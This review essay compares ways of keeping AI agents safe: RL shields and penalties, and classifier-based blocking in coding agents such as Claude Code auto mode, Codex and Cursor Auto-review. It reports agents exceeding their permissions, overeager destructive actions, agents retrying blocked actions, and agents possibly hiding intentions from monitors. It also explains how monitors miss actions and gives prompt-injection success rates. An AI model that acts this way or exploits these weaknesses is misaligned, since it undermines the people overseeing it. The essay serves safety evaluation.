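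These results support using penalties to train an agent that will keep its shield. They provide less evidence about whether the shield can be removed, because it stayed on throughout the final tests. Even an agent that needs corrections on only 1% of steps would need about two in a run of 200 steps, and beside a cliff one missing correction is enough to cause a fall.

### What happens when the shield is removed

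Könighofer and colleagues did remove the shield. They trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake, in which a snake wins by collecting all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. At each crossing, the shield estimated the chance of a collision over the next 15 steps and blocked any corridor where the risk exceeded a limit. An informed shield also gave the agent a reward of −100 for every blocked corridor, whether or not the agent had tried to enter it.

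During training, every shielded agent earned more reward than the agent with no shield. In one experiment, an agent designed to play cautiously earned slightly more reward under a lenient shield with penalties than under a plain shield. So the penalties gave the agent some useful information while the shield still protected it.

A second agent received no extra reward for caution and had an incentive to cut off its opponent, which meant getting dangerously close to it. After training, Könighofer and colleagues had each version play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

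| Training method | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a 1% risk limit | 698 | 906 |
| Same shield, plus penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with a 50% risk limit, plus penalties | 741 | 925 |

With a shield in place, all four versions did about equally well. Without it, the agent trained with a plain shield won 172 fewer games than the one trained without one. Adding penalties recovered 78 of those wins, a little under half. Penalties made the agent less dependent on the shield, but agents still learned more from real crashes.

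The comparison covers one trained policy for each method, so luck in training could account for some of the gap. But Könighofer and colleagues also tested the agents at regular intervals during training, and the agents trained without a shield caused fewer collisions in those tests too.

They suggest that the delay between an action and its consequences is the cause. The shield penalises an action that could lead to a collision several steps later, so the learner has trouble connecting the penalty with the danger. An unshielded snake that hits a wall of its own body gets −100 at the moment of impact, and can work out which earlier moves led to it. Learning this way requires crashes, which are harmless in a computer game but would be expensive with a real vehicle.

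Carr and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their agents learned in environments they could only partly observe, behind a shield that offered only safe actions, and they remained safe after the shield was removed. One likely reason for the difference is that Carr and colleagues withdrew the shield gradually, whereas Könighofer and colleagues removed it all at once. Gradual withdrawal gives an agent time to adjust while most of its behaviour is still safe.

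The masked robot in the cliff example suggests another possible reason. An agent that has found a rewarding safe route may stay on it only because it has no reason to try anything else. That can be enough in a familiar environment, but the agent hasn't learned where the boundary is and might try to cross it if an unexpected obstacle blocks the route. Carr and colleagues recommend phasing out a shield when it is overly strict and an occasional violation would be unfortunate but not critical.

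If their result holds more widely, it weakens the case for penalties, because it offers another way to reduce an agent's dependence on its shield. The natural next experiment would compare abrupt and gradual removal of the shield in agents trained with and without penalties.

### Penalties as a substitute for the shield

A simpler proposal is to do without a shield and penalise violations heavily. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, tested this on five simulated systems, including a car following another car, a voltage converter and an oil pump. They set the penalty for a violation at 0, 10, 100 or 1,000, repeated each training run ten times, and tested each resulting agent on 1,000 runs. These penalties applied to actual violations, whereas those discussed above applied to corrections.

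Larger penalties made the unshielded agents safer but did not guarantee safety. Agents with small penalties had the lowest operating costs, but they violated the safety rules.

One of the systems shows why a large penalty may not be enough. The agent has to keep a ball bouncing for two minutes, and it loses 1 point for each hit and 1,000 points if the ball stops bouncing. It learned an efficient strategy that used about 48 hits but was still unsafe. An agent that maximises its average score should accept a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing the ball if this saves a hit, because the risk lowers its score by only half a point on average. A larger penalty reduces the risk the agent will accept, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

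Pranger and Könighofer's 2026 experiments are consistent with this. In one, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, earning 1 point for reaching the goal and losing 1 for falling in. Over five training runs, the unshielded agents learned to earn a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. Agents with a shield that limited risk to 1% or 0.1% fell only a few times. Pranger and Könighofer did not test penalties for corrections, so their results neither confirm nor revise the earlier findings about such penalties.

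Brorholt and colleagues also provide some support for teaching the boundary during training. In the car-following task, they compared an agent trained with a shield to one that received a shield only after training. The first had an average cost of 6,912. The second had an average cost of 11,371, about 65% higher, and the shield had to correct it 13.5 times on average because it had learned a strategy that depended on unsafe actions.

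But the cheaper agent never received a penalty for a correction. The shield gave it a list of safe actions, and it learned to choose well among them. If the shield stays in place, masking may bring much of the benefit that supporters of penalties want. Penalties have a clearer advantage where masking isn't practical, for example when the system can check a single proposed action but can't list all the safe ones.

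### Do large penalties make agents too cautious?

An agent that is heavily penalised near a boundary may stay far away from it, even where getting close would be useful. Krasowski and colleagues mention an extreme case, a self-driving car whose safety check is so conservative that the car stays at the side of the road forever.

The size at which a penalty becomes excessive depends on whether the shield will stay. Suppose the robot can now choose between an inland path worth 5 points and a path along the cliff worth 8. On one trip in ten the cliff path has crumbled, which the robot can't see in advance. When this happens, the shield sends it inland, where it earns 5 points minus the penalty λ. On average, choosing the cliff path is worth

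0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (5 − λ) = 7.7 − 0.1λ

This is more than 5 when λ is below 27. With a penalty of 10, the robot takes the cliff path and accepts an occasional correction. With a penalty of 50, it always goes inland and gives up 2.7 points per trip for no gain in safety, since the shield would have caught it anyway.

Without the shield, the robot would fall on one trip in ten and lose 100 points. The cliff path would then be worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.8, and going inland would be the right choice. A penalty of 105 gives the path the same value during shielded training, because it turns the 5 points the robot earned into the 100-point loss it would have taken without the shield. That penalty is about right if the robot will later lose its shield, but far too large if it will keep it. The smaller penalty gives the best results with the shield, but a robot trained with it would fall on a tenth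 of its trips if the shield were removed.

A flat penalty is unlikely to match the danger in every case. In the Snake experiments, the strict shield blocked any corridor with more than a 1% risk of collision, and the learner received −100 for each, the same as for a defeat. But in a corridor with a 2% risk, the learner would lose only about 2 points on average, so the penalty was 50 times the expected loss. A penalty that rises with the estimated risk would be more accurate, provided the shield's estimates are good.

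Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments give the objection mixed support. They trained a robot to visit coloured regions in a grid while avoiding walls and, in the larger of two grids, a moving opponent. The robot either proposed one action at a time or ranked three, in which case the shield ran the highest-ranked safe one. In the larger grid, only the version with three ranked actions and no penalties found the best path. The versions with penalties learned a worse one, but so did the single-action version without penalties, so penalties were not the only cause.

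In the smaller grid, a robot with a shield and penalties for corrections reached the maximum reward, but a robot with large penalties and no shield never did. Defenders of penalties can therefore reply that a penalty must be very large to prevent accidents on its own, but only has to teach the agent when a shield already prevents them. Krasowski and colleagues found that a simple constant penalty was enough to improve performance on their tasks, although they warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning.

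### From small simulations to language models

All of these experiments use small simulated tasks, and there are several reasons to be careful about applying them to language-model agents.

The shields need a model of the environment that covers everything relevant to safety. Pranger and Könighofer's tool has to represent every state individually, which limits it to small problems. An agent that can run shell commands, browse the web and send email probably has too many possible states to list. Developers of these agents instead use classifiers and other language models to judge actions.

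Krasowski and colleagues' safety check may reject a safe action but never approves an unsafe one, as long as its model is correct. A language-model monitor makes both kinds of error, and most of its flags can be wrong when harmful actions are rare. If the agent were penalised for every flag, it could become overcautious about ordinary work and learn little about the real boundary.

It is also less clear what a penalty would teach a language-model agent. A snake at a crossing has a few corridors to choose from, and each is a distinct action with its own estimated value. A language-model agent can delete a folder with a standard command, a short script or a call to a file manager. A penalty for using the command may teach it not to delete folders, or only to avoid that command. Training might also teach it to hide what it is doing, because it writes much of the text that its monitor reads,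 whereas a snake can't change how the shield detects its position.

The Snake agents trained for 270,000 steps on the same map, so they could meet the same hazards many times. An agent that handles requests from different companies may meet a particular hazard only once. A penalty would help there only if the model could generalise from the hazards in its training to the new one.

The learners in these experiments started with no information about cliffs or collisions, so a shield that prevented every accident also removed their only way to learn about accidents. A language model has learned about deleted backups and leaked customer records from its training text before it takes its first action, so it may depend less on its corrector than the snakes did and have less to learn from penalties.

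## The case for blocking the action and explaining why

Warnings and penalties leave the final choice to the agent, and developers who favour blocking don't want safety to depend on that choice. They stop the action, then explain why, so that the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) make this case for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They argue that an agent built to complete the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. Codex therefore leaves the decision to a separate model that only judges whether the action should run.

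A block also works even if no one knows why the agent is about to do something dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives four possible causes. An agent may be overeager and do more than the user wanted, misjudge what its action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker planted, or pursue a goal of its own. A warning might be enough for an agent that has made an honest mistake, but there is less reason to expect it to work on one that an attacker has hijacked. A block stops the action in all four cases, provided the monitor recognises the danger.

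Auto mode applies this approach in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, Claude Code used to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that many had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead, and in August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

### How auto mode handles one action

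In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected the ones that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

Auto mode sends some actions to a classifier to be checked before they run, including the command to delete shared branches. File reads skip this check because they change nothing, and routine edits to the project's own files skip it because the user can review them through version control.

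The classifier starts with a fast filter that outputs a single yes-or-no token, without reasoning, and is instructed to block if uncertain. Most actions pass this filter and run immediately.

If the filter flags the command, the same model runs a slower check on the same input, reasoning about what the command would actually do, whether it matches a rule about dangerous actions, whether an exception applies, and whether the user authorised it. Here the request was vague and the deletion would be permanent, so the classifier blocks the command.

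The agent then receives the refusal in place of the command's output, along with an instruction to respect the limit in good faith and find a safer path without trying to get round the block. It might delete only the local branches, or show the user a list of the shared ones and ask whether to delete them. Anthropic calls this deny-and-continue.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the outputs because attackers can hide instructions in them. As a result, the classifier can't always tell whether the agent looked up the name of the job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

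Anthropic also varied how much text the classifier received. Including the explanations and outputs made it worse at catching overeager actions. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

### How much of an explanation the agent gets

The explanation is supposed to keep the work going, but in auto mode it is often very short. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* in September 2026, the reason given in most sessions was the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", because the classifier scored an action's severity without writing an explanation. By late November, Anthropic described a slightly fuller message, which usually names the rule that the action matched. The agent that tried to delete the shared branches might receive the label "Git Destructive".

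A label identifies the kind of rule the agent broke, but not which part of the command caused the problem. In Mou and colleagues' experiment with ToolSafe, agents completed more tasks when they saw a full analysis than when they saw only a safety rating. Agents in auto mode may therefore complete fewer tasks than they would with a fuller explanation. The difference could be small, because a strong coding agent can probably connect "Git Destructive" with the deletion it just proposed.

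The reason can also help the user see what permission is missing. Many of auto mode's rules are soft, meaning the user can lift the block by naming the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. Hard rules, such as the built-in one against sending private data to outsiders, apply whatever the user says.

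### What happens after repeated blocks

An agent can try again after a refusal, and every attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, the rate Anthropic measured on real examples in March. If its mistakes were independent, an agent that proposed three dangerous actions would get at least one through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³).

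Auto mode limits these attempts by stopping to ask a human after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. Any action that auto mode allows resets the first count. The second count covers the whole session, so an agent that keeps proposing forbidden actions between ordinary ones can still reach the limit. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

Some runs have no human to ask, such as a job that starts automatically overnight. In the March design, auto mode ended these runs when they reached a limit. Anthropic has since changed this so that the agent keeps working, although the blocked action still doesn't run (*Choose a permission mode*, September).

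The new rule stops repeated false positives from ending a long unattended job. But it removes the cap on how many dangerous actions an agent can propose when nobody is watching, which is when a cap would be most useful.

### Why auto mode only warns in two places

In auto mode, a separate probe scans what the agent's tools return, including web pages and files. If some text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the agent still receives it, along with a warning to distrust it and focus on what the user asked for.

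Auto mode also uses a warning when a subagent, a second agent that handles part of the task, returns its results. The classifier can block the delegation at the start, and the subagent's actions go through the same checks as the main agent's. But if the classifier flags the finished work, the main agent still receives the results, with a security warning at the top.

The most likely reason for warning here and blocking elsewhere is that reading a suspicious page does no damage by itself. The agent would have to act on what it read, and a classifier that never saw the planted text would check that action. Similarly, the subagent has already acted by the time it reports, so discarding the report would not undo its actions.

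Withholding information can also deprive the agent of something valuable. A web page with one suspicious line may contain the answer the user needs, and a subagent's report may be the result of an hour of work. An agent can often find a safer alternative to a blocked command, but it may have no substitute for a withheld page.

These two warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic expects agents to heed warnings, because a block can still stop most harmful actions if an agent ignores them. The main exception is harm that needs no further action, such as a false claim from the page that the agent repeats to the user.

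### Accuracy and the cost of a false positive

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders, and 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

| Version of the classifier | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
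| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false positives, but it lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Because there were only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

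How much a false positive matters depends on what happens next. Suppose an agent takes 200 checked actions, all of them harmless, and the classifier wrongly blocks each one with a probability of 0.4%. The average number of false positives is 200 × 0.004, or 0.8. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

If each false positive leads to one retry, the average run takes about one extra step. If a false positive ends the session, 55% of runs fail even though the agent did nothing wrong. An agent that restarted from the beginning after each failure would need about 307 checked actions on average to finish the task, roughly 50% more than it would need without false positives.

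This helps explain why deny-and-continue appeals to developers. The slower check is worth having because, with the fast filter alone, the average run would contain 17 false positives, and about one run in four would reach the limit of 20.

Some users' agents will probably need more than one retry after a false positive, because false positives often share a cause. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, for instance that a company server is trusted. An agent that needs this server could be blocked every time. If the errors were independent, the chance of three harmless actions in a row all being blocked would be about 1 in 16 million, so a string of wrong blocks almost certainly has a shared cause.

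Even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks can be wrong if dangerous actions are rare enough. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a block even if none of those actions were dangerous.

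### Auto mode compared with human approval

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's requests. At one point, the experimenters replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

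The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. However, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests in real work, which suggests that they are inattentive there too.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. In 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the agent took an action graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure was 6.3% for sessions with manual approval.

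This second comparison is weaker because users chose which mode to work in. Vorwerck interviewed a Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems and checks every step himself. If other users do the same, the manual sessions would include more of the work where serious harm is possible, which could explain some of the gap.

Outside companies carried out other tests for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

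Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% with auto mode off, so there was little for the classifier to prevent. Blocking seemed to make more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

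Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests, and auto mode is its own product. The tests compare auto mode with human approval or with no check, so they provide good evidence that a classifier can be more reliable than a tired human, but no evidence about whether a block works better than a warning or a penalty.

### An independent test with ambiguous instructions

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for an earlier version of auto mode. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions, such as cancelling a user's old jobs when other people had jobs with similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

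Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Among only the actions that reached its classifier, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The agent safely completed 32.8% of the tasks with auto mode and 29.7% without it, a difference of only four tasks.

Ji and colleagues chose borderline cases on purpose, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's figures for ordinary work. The results do suggest that those figures may not hold when the user's instructions are vague. At a false positive rate of 31.9%, three safe actions in a row would all be blocked about 3% of the time, so the limit on consecutive blocks would often interrupt legitimate work.

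### How Codex and Cursor return a block

Codex and Cursor, another coding tool, both have a feature called Auto-review that works similarly. The main differences are in how much the reviewer can read and what the agent receives after a block.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that get a check | Most commands and network access | Requests to act outside the sandbox | Actions that need a judgement in context |
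| What the reviewer reads | User messages and the agent's commands | Messages, commands and tool outputs | The action in context, and project files if needed |
| What the agent receives | Usually the name of a rule | A written rationale | A written explanation |
| When the user gets involved | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 blocks in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, or when the agent asks | After some blocks |

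Codex can work freely inside a restricted environment called the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues present an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer checked the other 720 and refused 7. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The reviewer also accepted 99.1% of a sample of requests from real sessions, which the researchers compared with users' own approvals. It caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. These results look similar to Anthropic's, but the two companies used different test cases, so the figures don't show which reviewer is better.

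OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes instructions that forbid the agent from pursuing the same outcome indirectly after a refusal. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask. If the reviewer runs out of time, Codex tells the agent that this doesn't prove the action is unsafe. The user can approve one retry of the exact refused action, but the reviewer still checks it and can refuse again.

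Codex's limit counts only the last 50 reviews, so an occasional false positive will never trigger it, however long the agent works. Claude Code's limit of 20 covers the whole session, so a 0.4% false positive rate would trigger it after about 5,000 checked actions on average.

Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats, because the agent can often use the explanation for a block to find another way. The 4% includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%.

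Gomes and McPeak also ran the same test cases repeatedly to look for inconsistent verdicts. When the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, the usual cause was an unclear policy. Consistency is especially important when the agent can retry, because if verdicts vary at random, the agent may get a dangerous action through on a later attempt or abandon a harmless one.

### Do agents respect a block?

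The best measure of respect for a block would be how often agents pursue the same outcome in another way afterwards.

In a related test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they exceeded their permissions. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 0%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

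These tests measure whether a model stays within its permitted scope, not how it reacts to a refusal, so the 0% does not show that the model always respects blocks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

The difference between the two models still supports enforcement. A developer who relied on the agent to stay within its scope would have had very different protection with Sol than with Astra, whereas a block applies equally to both.

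Astra's written reasoning also contains less incriminating information than Sol's, which makes checking Astra's actions more valuable. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model strategically hiding its intentions could still make a request that looks harmless, and they recommend using other kinds of monitoring alongside the reviewer.

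## Whether agents act on the warnings they get

Most of the guardrails described so far both warn the agent and block the action, so their results don't show how much the agent's response to the warning contributed. Zhao and colleagues separated the two effects by giving agents risk predictions either as advice they could ignore or as a check they had to pass.

### Optional advice compared with an enforced check

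The predictions come from a language model that Zhao and colleagues call a world model. It reads the situation, the proposed action and the safety rules, and predicts what the action will lead to. In the main experiment, the world model and the agent are the same model in two roles. There are three conditions:

- With no prediction, the agent chooses an action and takes it.
- With optional advice, the agent has a tool that returns a prediction about any action it is considering. The agent decides whether to use the tool and what to do with the answer.
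- With an enforced check, a guard requests a prediction before each eligible action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The agent reads the feedback and proposes something else, which the guard checks again.

The first set of tasks comes from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital work such as filing a compliance report or making a group reservation. Its safety score runs from 0 to 100, and an agent loses points for using tools it shouldn't, opening data outside its role, or sending information where it isn't allowed. A separate completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. Each cell in the table shows the safety score, then the completion score.

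| Agent | No prediction | Optional advice | Enforced check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 / 83.63 | 73.40 / 84.42 | 85.10 / 82.41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.51 / 88.07 | 70.12 / 88.21 | 72.20 / 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.41 / 85.69 | 62.54 / 84.22 | 74.50 / 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.51 / 89.81 | 75.12 / 83.31 | 78.29 / 85.15 |

Advice changed the four models' safety scores by between −3.41 and +2.61 points, and the average fell by about half a point. The enforced check raised all four scores, by between 2.69 and 10.09 points.

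Enforcement used about 850,000 tokens per task, 6.3 times as many as running without predictions, because the guard kept requesting predictions and the agent kept revising. It also lowered GLM's completion by more than eight points. The advice roughly doubled the number of tokens without a consistent gain in safety.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with two other models making the predictions, and ran a new no-prediction baseline each time. The predictor should not affect those baselines, yet their three safety scores range from 76.81 to 78.79, so a change of two points in either direction is hard to interpret. The evidence that advice made Qwen less safe looks stronger, because advice lowered its safety score with all three predictors, by 3.41, 4.78 and 5.90 points. Enforcement raised the score with all three.

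### Mixed results in household tasks

Zhao and colleagues also used IS-Bench, which simulates household jobs such as cleaning an electric fan. Enforcement did not reliably help in these tests. The share of runs in which the agent finished the task and passed every safety check rose from 20.38% to 32.98% for Gemini but fell from 28.29% to 21.15% for GLM. It changed by less than two percentage points for the other two models.

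With optional advice, GPT-5.6 Terra's share fell from 27.50% to 22.00%. Terra never asked for the advice, so reading predictions can't have caused the drop. Either the tool's presence distracted the agent or the results vary by several points from run to run. Only the larger changes in this environment therefore deserve much weight.

An enforced check can fail even when the agent cooperates. In one household run, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the pour and advised switching the strip off. The agent tried, but the simulator had no way to switch off that strip. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the guard let the action through. The strip was still live, and the run failed its safety check.

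### Asking for advice, changing course and becoming safer

An agent can fail to benefit from advice by never requesting it, by reading it but keeping the same plan, or by changing its plan in a way that doesn't remove the danger. Zhao and colleagues recorded all three failures in the digital tasks.

| Agent | Runs in which it asked for advice | Changed its action afterwards | Corrected an unsafe action |
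|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47.5% | 95.3% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.9% | 89.9% | 20% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 41.8% | 90.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 88.1% | 0% |

Each column has its own denominator, so the figures in a row can't be multiplied together. Agents that asked for advice nearly always changed their next action, but they seldom replaced an unsafe action with a safe one. Terra's safety score rose by 2.61 points with no recorded corrections, which is another reason to suspect that the small gains are due to chance.

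The agent had to request the advice, and in more than half of the runs it never did. An agent that hasn't noticed a danger has little reason to ask about it, so optional advice is least likely to reach the agents that need it most. The experiment therefore shows that offering advice achieves little, but it doesn't test warnings that the agent cannot avoid reading.

Advice can also reassure an agent that should have kept checking. In one run, the agent drafted a compliance report and asked the world model whether it was safe to file. The model found no personal data and returned a risk score of zero. The agent cited this score, filed the report, and broke a rule about access to records. Zhao and colleagues describe two other runs in which agents treated a zero as confirmation. One also led to a recorded violation, but the other was harmless because the agent had already checked its facts.

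### How many risks the predictions missed

Agents can't heed warnings they never receive. To find out how often that happens, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models recorded runs, cut off partway, and asked whether the next action or a specified later one would break a rule. Two of their measures were:

accuracy = correct predictions / all predictions

recall = risky actions flagged / all risky actions

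A predictor can have high accuracy but poor recall. If 10 of 100 actions are risky and it flags two of those and nothing else, its accuracy is 92% but its recall is only 20%.

Several models had fairly high accuracy but missed many of the risks, particularly in household tasks where they had only general safety guidance or rules drawn from other tasks. Recall fell sharply for several of them when they had to judge an action beyond the next one. Seeing all of the task's own rules could help, but did not always produce the highest accuracy.

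A missed risk does more damage when the agent has asked for advice, because the agent receives a low risk score. The adviser is therefore partly responsible for the weak results.

### What happened when the feedback was wrong

Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback in the enforced condition to see whether agents use the information in warnings. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B.

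| What the agent reads after a check | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and no check | 76.81 | 83.63 |
| The normal prediction | 85.10 | 82.41 |
| Unrelated text | 88.56 | 71.92 |
| An inverted prediction | 90.13 | 13.67 |
| The result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.71 | 78.30 |

The unrelated text was readable but useless, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. The guard kept the original risk judgement, so it could still stop risky actions, but the agent wasn't told why. Safety rose by 3.46 points and completion fell by 10.49. The guard kept Qwen within the rules without the explanation, but Qwen needed the explanation to find another way to finish.

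The test with inverted predictions also reversed the guard's decisions, so the guard blocked actions that looked safe and allowed those that looked risky. It probably blocked most of the agent's ordinary work, and an agent that can do hardly anything breaks few rules. Gemini, for example, scored 100 for safety but earned only 4.70% of the available credit. The safety score of 90.13 in this test therefore doesn't show that agents do best when they are told the opposite of the truth.

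Gemini did seem to use the content of the feedback. When Zhao and colleagues removed the explanation, damaged its key phrases or replaced it with unrelated text, Gemini's safety and completion both fell. GLM behaved more like Qwen, with higher safety and lower completion. Gemini also gained the most from the sandbox, where the guard runs the action in a separate copy of the environment and reports what happened. Its safety rose from 72.20 with normal predictions to 82.38, and its completion rose slightly. But the sandbox also gave the guard more accurate information, so some of that gain may come from better decisions about what to block.

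For two of the three models, then, the interruption was enough to improve safety, and the warning's content mainly helped the agent finish the task. The guard was switched on for all of these alterations. A more direct test would give agents unrelated or inverted text as advice they were free to ignore. If their behaviour stayed the same, they would not be using the content.

### Warnings the agent has to read

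Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested a warning that arrives without a request. They write rules for an agent's procedure in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. For example,

G(search → F cite)

means that the agent must eventually follow every search with a citation. Before each tool call, software checks whether the call would break a rule. The first time, it stops the call and sends a warning. If the agent repeats the call with the same arguments, the software lets it through. The agent therefore has to read the warning but keeps the final choice.

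Agents insisted on the original call in only 2.4% of about 135,000 flagged events. The rate ranged from 0.16% when agents took a wrong branch of the procedure to 4.08% when they used the wrong arguments. Compliance with the rules rose for five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved the most, from 0.596 to 0.867 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is the best evidence that agents respond to warnings they can't miss, but it shares some problems with the action changes in Zhao and colleagues' study. An agent counts as having listened if it doesn't repeat the identical call, even if its next call breaks the same rule in a new way. There were about 54 flagged events per run, which suggests many agents kept making mistakes, although one call can probably break several rules. Heeding the warnings also didn't always help with the task. The share of correct final answers fell for five of the seven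 models, including a drop from 94.4% to 71.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The tasks were synthetic arithmetic exercises and the warnings concerned the correct procedure, so an agent had nothing to gain by ignoring them. A warning that obstructs the agent's goal is a harder test.

Enforcement can improve results even when the agent has every reason to act on a warning. *EviACT* (2026) describes a system that repairs software bugs and checks, among other things, whether each repair compiles. In one version, the agent sees the results of the checks but may carry on regardless. In the other, a failed check stops it from moving to the next stage. With the same model and checks, the advisory version fixed 72.7% of 300 bugs and the enforced version 81.0%. Enforcement was also cheaper, at about $0.01 per bug compared with $0.034. So enforcement doesn't always carry the high cost of Zhao and colleagues'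 guard. Its overall cost depends on how much the check costs and how much wasted work it prevents.

### Rules stated in advance

A developer can also warn the agent before it starts by putting the rules in its prompt. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tests this on office tasks where the facts needed to apply a rule are hidden. In one task, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder includes a "Team Reference Sheet" that only HR and managers may see, but the sheet's name doesn't indicate this.

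Five models each attempted 60 risky tasks. Without the rules, they committed violations in 286 of 300 cases. With general rules in the prompt, they committed 122. The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Violations without rules | Violations with rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 59 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 of 60 | 19 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 of 60 | 19 of 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
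| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 of 60 | 15 of 60 |

Even in the best result, agents committed violations in a quarter of the risky cases. An agent can't reliably apply a rule about restricted documents when it doesn't know which documents are restricted, so these violations aren't simply disobedience. The prompt also told agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably discouraged them from finding out which ones were. The improvement may come partly from general caution. Wu and Gong also counted violations on 60 harmless tasks, but that count doesn't measure whether agents had started to decline harmless requests.

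A warning could give an agent the missing fact just as it is about to act. Wu and Gong built a checker called Sentinel that has access to the hidden information. Sentinel's explanation in one example is that the agent has read an internal financial report and so can't send its summary to an outside contact. Sentinel classified 93.0% of the recorded runs correctly, but those runs had already finished, so the result doesn't show how agents would respond to its explanations.

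Reminders also work better against some attacks than others. *Risky-Bench* (2026) added safety rules to the prompts of seven agents doing delivery tasks. The success rate of attacks in the user's instructions fell from 20.3% to 4.6%. Attacks through tool output still succeeded 45.3% of the time, and attacks through the agent's own code succeeded 43.4% of the time.

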